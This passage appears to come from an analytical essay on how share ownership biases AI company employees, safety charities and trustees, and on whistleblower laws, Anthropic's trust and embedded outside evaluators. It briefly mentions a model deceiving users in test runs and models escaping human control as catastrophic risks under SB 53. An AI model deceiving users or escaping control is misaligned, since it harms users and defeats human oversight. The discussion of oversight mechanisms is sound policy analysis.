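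Participants also disagreed about who benefits when somebody refuses equity. One argued that refusing mattered most for people whose judgment the public may one day need to trust. Another thought a warning was more credible from someone who would lose money if others heeded it. But outsiders cannot easily tell which warnings would cost a shareholder money. Inside the company, an employee who owns shares can tell colleagues that they would all share the cost of a delay. Having no equity therefore probably makes it easier to reassure the public, though owning shares may help a person persuade other staff.

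One Anthropic employee considered irrevocably giving away all their shares, mainly so that the company would have someone whom outsiders could see was not biased by money. They pledged half, the most that qualified for matching donations. They later wondered if even that was a mistake, because the pledge restricted the money to charities and political donations might do more good. A binding pledge is more credible to outsiders, but the donor can't change it if they later decide it was a mistake.

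### Charities that expect the money

Pledges spread the conflict to organisations outside AI companies. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

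The dependence is most awkward for groups that study AI safety, since they may need to criticise the companies where their donors work. Suppose such a group receives $6 million of its $10 million annual budget from 40 Anthropic employees, who give $150,000 each. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 0.1 per cent and gifts fell in proportion, the group would lose $6,000. If the report offended ten donors and they stopped giving, the group would lose $1.5 million. Like an employee who fears dismissal, the group has much more to lose from damaged relationships than from a lower share price.

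An AI safety group funded by AI company employees can grow cautious without receiving a complaint if its director wonders how those donors will react to a report critical of their employer. The donors might welcome the report. Many give to AI safety because they are worried about it, and someone like Hubinger, who says publicly that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence, seems unlikely to punish others for agreeing.

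Staff donations could also make some groups less dependent on a single large funder. One such funder is Coefficient Giving, created by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. But donors who share an employer provide less independence than the same number of unconnected donors, because their wealth rises and falls together and they hear many of the same arguments at work.

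Tuna and Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removed their personal financial conflict, but as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success.

Critics already use such links to discredit warnings about AI. Crozier (2026) reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies back several organisations that publicise the technology's harms. A shared funder does not show that the warnings are false or that the company ordered them. The same money could also make a group too gentle with Anthropic, so listeners have reason to doubt the group whether it attacks AI companies in general or spares this one.

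A similar question applies to Anthropic's trustees. Lichtenberg notes that Neil Shah, the chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and once helped manage GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Nothing suggests that this has affected his decisions, and he can be financially disinterested in the sense Anthropic intends. But global health charities are among those hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff, so a trustee who owns no shares may still have a professional interest in the value of the staff's shares.

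Charities that own Anthropic shares do not necessarily gain influence over the company. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that two contracts in the IPO filings irrevocably give Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders. A charity that sells donated shares as soon as it receives them no longer has an interest in the share price, but it will still hope for more gifts from the same donors.

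## Contracts, laws and governance meant to reduce the conflict

Employees who make charitable pledges still have reasons to want a high share price, so reducing the conflict takes other measures. Contracts, whistleblower laws and rewards can reduce what employees stand to lose by speaking up. To deal with self-serving bias, the employee has to give up the shares, or someone without shares has to make the decision.

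### What companies have promised

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by 13 people in June 2024, proposes four principles for AI companies to accept. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would also support a culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets. Finally, they would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

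Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two came from Google DeepMind, and one of them, Neel Nanda, had signed Anthropic's secret severance agreement. Six signers withheld their names. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

"Hindering" is broad enough to cover exclusion from a tender offer as well as cancellation, so the first principle would have ruled out both of OpenAI's threats. The principle does not cover unvested equity. It would protect $3.32 million for the hypothetical employee with 70,000 shares and leave $2.49 million at risk. For the newer colleague, who has only 5,000 vested shares, it would protect $415,000 out of $5.81 million.

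No frontier AI developer appears to have bound itself to all four principles. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement terms, except mutual ones, and in October 2024 published a policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic added a promise to its main safety policy not to use nondisparagement clauses in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let anyone who signed such a clause say so. These promises address bans on criticism, but a company can rewrite its own policies.

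A company could make a firmer commitment by promising in each grant agreement never to cancel vested equity, or treat a holder worse in a share sale, because of what that person has said. Former employees could enforce that promise in court. A company that does not intend to punish critics would lose nothing by including it, so a refusal would suggest that the company wants to be able to punish them.

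### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI staff who warn of a danger even if nobody has broken a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state's older whistleblower law covered only reports of illegal acts. The new protection applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

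The danger must also be very large. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as a model that gives expert help with biological weapons or escapes human control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person.

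SB 53 protects employees best in cases that resemble accounting fraud. Any employee, covered or not, can report that a company has broken the law, and SB 53 itself forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who knows that the company never ran a safety test it claims to have run would therefore be well protected. A researcher who saw a model deceive its users in three out of a hundred test runs would have much less protection, because the law counts deception by a model as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic.

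The law also does not protect a post on X or an interview. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, it forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the listed reports. It would have overridden OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement for a report to the attorney general but left the agreement's ban on public criticism in place. It would not have protected Coxon's posts either.

Legislators narrowed California's AI safety law before passing it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. The final version is also unclear about which employees it covers. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the safety team. An engineer with $2.49 million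 of unvested shares who blew the whistle would have to risk them without knowing whether a court would find that the law applied.

Lawyers disagree about the penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers under California's law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that victims of retaliation can sue for damages and that penalties reach $1 million per violation. The Institute for Law & AI puts the penalty for retaliation at $10,000, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every five seconds at its third-quarter rate. The $1 million figure seems to apply to the law's transparency duties.

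*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) criticizes SB 53 for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. This matters most to people who report a danger that breaks no law, because they may have to rely on SB 53 alone. Someone who reports a violation can also sue under California's older whistleblower statute, since SB 53's remedies are in addition to existing ones (*California Code, Labor Code*, FindLaw).

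For someone with unvested equity, the law's most useful remedy is probably an injunction, a court order that could require the company to take the employee back and that stays in force while the company appeals. The hypothetical employee's shares vest at $103,750 a month, so a year back in the job would be worth about $1.2 million. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company also has to prove it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help in a dispute like Aschenbrenner's, where the two sides gave different reasons for the dismissal. The law does not help an employee who resigns in protest, because the company has not retaliated.

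SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for the board. But if only two people ran a test, an anonymous report about it will do little to hide who sent it. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must show reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation, so someone who reports an honest hunch and is identified may have no claim. No court appears to have applied the new section yet.

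### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect people who take concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. In June 2026, Legisletter still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee as the latest action. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, and blames restrictive severance and secrecy agreements for discouraging reports.

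The bill covers security lapses as well as violations of law, so it would probably have protected Aschenbrenner's memo about model theft, which does not fit SB 53's list of dangers well. A dismissed employee could complain to the Labor Department, and sue if the department did not act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. It also says employees could not sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped anyone from reporting to Congress.

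The value of double back pay would depend on whether a court counted shares as pay. If the hypothetical employee earned $400,000 a year and won after 18 months, an award based on salary alone would be $1.2 million, less than half of the $2.49 million in shares lost through dismissal. If the court also counted the shares that would have vested in that time, the award would rise by $3.7 million at the offer price. Judges have sometimes included lost stock in an employee's damages, but it would be worth specifying in the bill whether shares count.

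### European rules

Since August 2026 the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports about breaches of its AI Act, which sets safety duties for the makers of the most capable models. The directive protects more people than either American text, including contractors, former workers, shareholders and, the Institute for Law & AI notes, family members. In the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI, the lack of protection for relatives in the American texts could stop someone from speaking out.

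The directive also protects workers who go to the press if an official report has brought no proper response within the time limit, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law, and national courts decide each case. Contracts cannot waive the protection. The European Commission's AI Office has also opened an anonymous reporting channel.

The main limit is that most frontier researchers work in California or London, where staff could rarely rely on an EU country's employment law. British law does protect workers who report a danger to health or safety, even one short of a catastrophe, and does not cap compensation if they are unfairly dismissed for doing so. It is older and more general than SB 53 but may protect OpenAI's London staff better, since they receive most of their pay in shares.

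None of these laws appears to mention shares, so the table gives the most likely reading of each for someone who has made a protected report.

| Law | Vested equity | Unvested equity | Access to share sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Company may not cancel it in retaliation | Reinstatement, perhaps damages | Unclear, especially for former staff |
| Federal bill (not passed) | Same, and no contract can waive the right | Reinstatement and double back pay | Unclear |
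| EU directive | Same, and no contract can waive the right | Compensation under national law | Probably protected, including for former staff |

### Paying people to speak

None of these laws pays whistleblowers. The best-known American programme that could apply to AI companies is the SEC's, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in successful cases above $1 million. Its largest award so far was $279 million, in 2023. The programme covers only securities violations, but a listed company makes many more statements to investors than a private one. If Anthropic told shareholders that a model had passed a test it had failed, an employee who reported this might qualify for an award.

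For the hypothetical employee's share of a penalty to match the $2.49 million lost on dismissal, the penalty would have to be between $8.3 million and $24.9 million, depending on the size of the share. The $10 million that the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid over its confidentiality agreements falls in that range. But the employee has to decide whether to report before knowing the outcome. With a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million penalty, the maximum share has an expected value of $300,000, while a one-in-five chance of dismissal has an expected cost of about $500,000. False Claims Act cases in health care suggest that rewards work better for very large frauds.

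A reward also gives employees a financial reason to find wrongdoing. This does little harm when an agency has to prove a violation before anyone is paid. Rewards would be a worse idea for judgments about uncertain dangers, because an evaluator who could earn one might sincerely overestimate a risk, just as an evaluator who owns shares might underestimate it.

Donors could instead compensate people for the equity they lose. A promise to replace any vested equity that a company cancelled might be very cheap. If OpenAI's account is right, a fund that offered this in 2024 would never have paid out, but it would have let departing staff refuse to sign without fearing for their savings. Replacing unvested shares would cost far more, about $25 million for ten people like the hypothetical employee. It would also pay people who were leaving anyway, and companies could dismiss everyone who took the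 money as a paid critic.

Insiders currently get mostly advice rather than money. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that charities such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative offer free legal and technical help, but argues that reporting a catastrophic risk should not depend on charity and on people willing to lose their livelihoods.

### Disclosing, stepping aside and selling

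The easiest personal measure is to disclose a financial interest, as Hilton did when he commented on OpenAI. Listeners can then discount what they hear, but they have to guess by how much, and the speaker is no less biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher estimates, and the people they advised discounted them too little. Advisers may feel that a warning entitles them to exaggerate more.

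Recusal means that a person with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. American federal judges must withdraw from a case if they own even one share in a party to it, which works because other judges are available. At an AI company, nearly everyone who understands a new model well enough to judge it also owns equity, so a strict rule would exclude nearly all the experts. A looser rule that might work would let staff with the largest holdings present evidence on a release but leave the recommendation to colleagues with less at stake, though those colleagues would often be junior to them.

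Selling shares removes an employee's financial interest in them. If the hypothetical employee sold all 40,000 vested shares, a halving of the price would cost about $1.2 million instead of $2.9 million, but quitting would still cost $2.49 million. Selling therefore does more to protect employees' judgment than their freedom to speak out. Lock-ups delay this benefit. An employee who could sell only the 7,000 shares in Anthropic's first lock-up release would have reduced the loss from a halving by 10 per cent.

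Employees could also reduce their exposure to the share price without selling, by hedging with a contract that pays out when the shares fall. Companies commonly forbid staff to hedge because it defeats the purpose of paying them in shares, and lock-up agreements usually forbid it as well. A company that wanted unbiased evaluators could make an exception for them, but it would need to cap the hedge, since an evaluator who hedged too much would profit from bad news.

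### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to give people without shares authority over those who have them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders decide the other three through a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Four of the five trustee seats are filled. Besides Shah, the chair, Lichtenberg lists the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

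Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in the company, so neither a falling share price nor the loss of unvested equity should influence them. This addresses equity's effect on judgment more directly than any whistleblower law. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. It cannot stop a release itself and can only choose directors who might.

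Those directors may have a conflict of interest too. Anthropic's rules for early share sales covered directors as well as staff, so some directors apparently own shares. The trustees also depend on the company for information, and the people who know most about its models are employees with millions of dollars in equity. Biased reports from those employees could mislead even an unbiased trustee.

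The trust also had less control in practice than its formal majority suggested. In early October 2026 one of its four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the two groups. His shares were worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires further approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

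When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As of October 2026 the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check the exact conditions. Critics used to worry that big investors would buy enough votes to change the trust. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, now hold stock that carries no general vote, and the founders can outvote public shareholders. A challenge is therefore more likely to come from insiders, which makes Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust important.

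Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made their career in AI research. This matters more if they have to judge whether a technical warning is serious than if their job is to notice when directors put profit first. The trust should gain influence over time. The founders' special share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in its holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

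### Votes for employees

Employees' Class E shares at Anthropic carry a vote only on "certain limited matters", according to the cover of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right about overruling the trust, they include changes to the trust's powers.

Such a vote could protect the public or endanger it. The founders could not weaken the trust without their staff's agreement, so a workforce that believed in the company's mission could stop them. But if the trustees chose directors who paused a major model, the same staff could help remove the obstacle. Class E shares pay nothing, but the people who vote them also own other shares, with a median value of about $10 million. In November 2023, when a share sale was at stake, over 90 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter against their board,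 even though they had no formal vote.

One employee's vote will rarely decide the result, so voting against their own financial interest costs an employee almost nothing. The greater danger is that owning shares has already changed what employees think is right, as owning financial assets did for the Israeli voters. Employees would judge better if they heard from someone independent before voting, and they would vote more freely if managers could not see their votes.

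### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can read the same test results as employees without owning shares in the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. The company compared them to the examiners that American regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will give METR this access regardless of what other companies do, but wants its other proposals for slowing down to apply to the whole industry.

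OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess it from inside, each within a set scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter a great deal if it lasts past a model's release.

Neither company appears to have published who pays for this work. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. METR has said in the past that it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Apollo Research has worked for AI companies under contract. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a start-up with outside investors, including OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which invested in 2025. Anthropic's stake is small, but an outsider judging a harsh Goodfire report on OpenAI would want to know about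 it.

Evaluators who take no fee still need access. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and the evaluator would lose the information its reputation depends on. This gives evaluators some incentive to please the company, although Transformer argues that they do not face the same conflicting incentives as insiders, which is true of share prices. SB 53 does not protect evaluation firms from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation.

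Bank examiners may also hold back criticism, even though they are generally barred from owning shares in the banks they supervise. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften her finding that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason for her dismissal, and the courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without settling the facts. If her account is right, daily contact and deference were enough to discourage criticism. Unlike bank examiners, METR has no legal powers as a regulator and relies only on its agreement with Anthropic.

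### The case for keeping equity

Equity helps AI companies hire and keep good people, including safety researchers. A company that stopped offering it would lose many of them to rivals, and the ones who left might be those whose warnings managers take most seriously. Replacing it all with cash would have cost OpenAI about $6 billion in 2025.

Equity gives employees a share of money that would otherwise go mostly to founders and investors. If AI makes its owners enormously rich, it seems fairer for thousands of employees to be among them. Equity can also make employees more independent once they have sold enough shares to live without the job. If employees held no equity, investors would still press the company to release models, and fewer people inside could afford to risk their jobs by objecting.

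These arguments for equity are strong for most employees but weaker for the small group who test models or advise on releases. Paying 100 evaluators $1.5 million a year in cash instead of shares would cost $150 million, about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Some would refuse because they expect the shares to rise, and colleagues might listen less to people who would lose nothing from a delay. Cash pay would stop the share price from influencing the evaluators' judgment, but they could still fear losing a very well-paid job.
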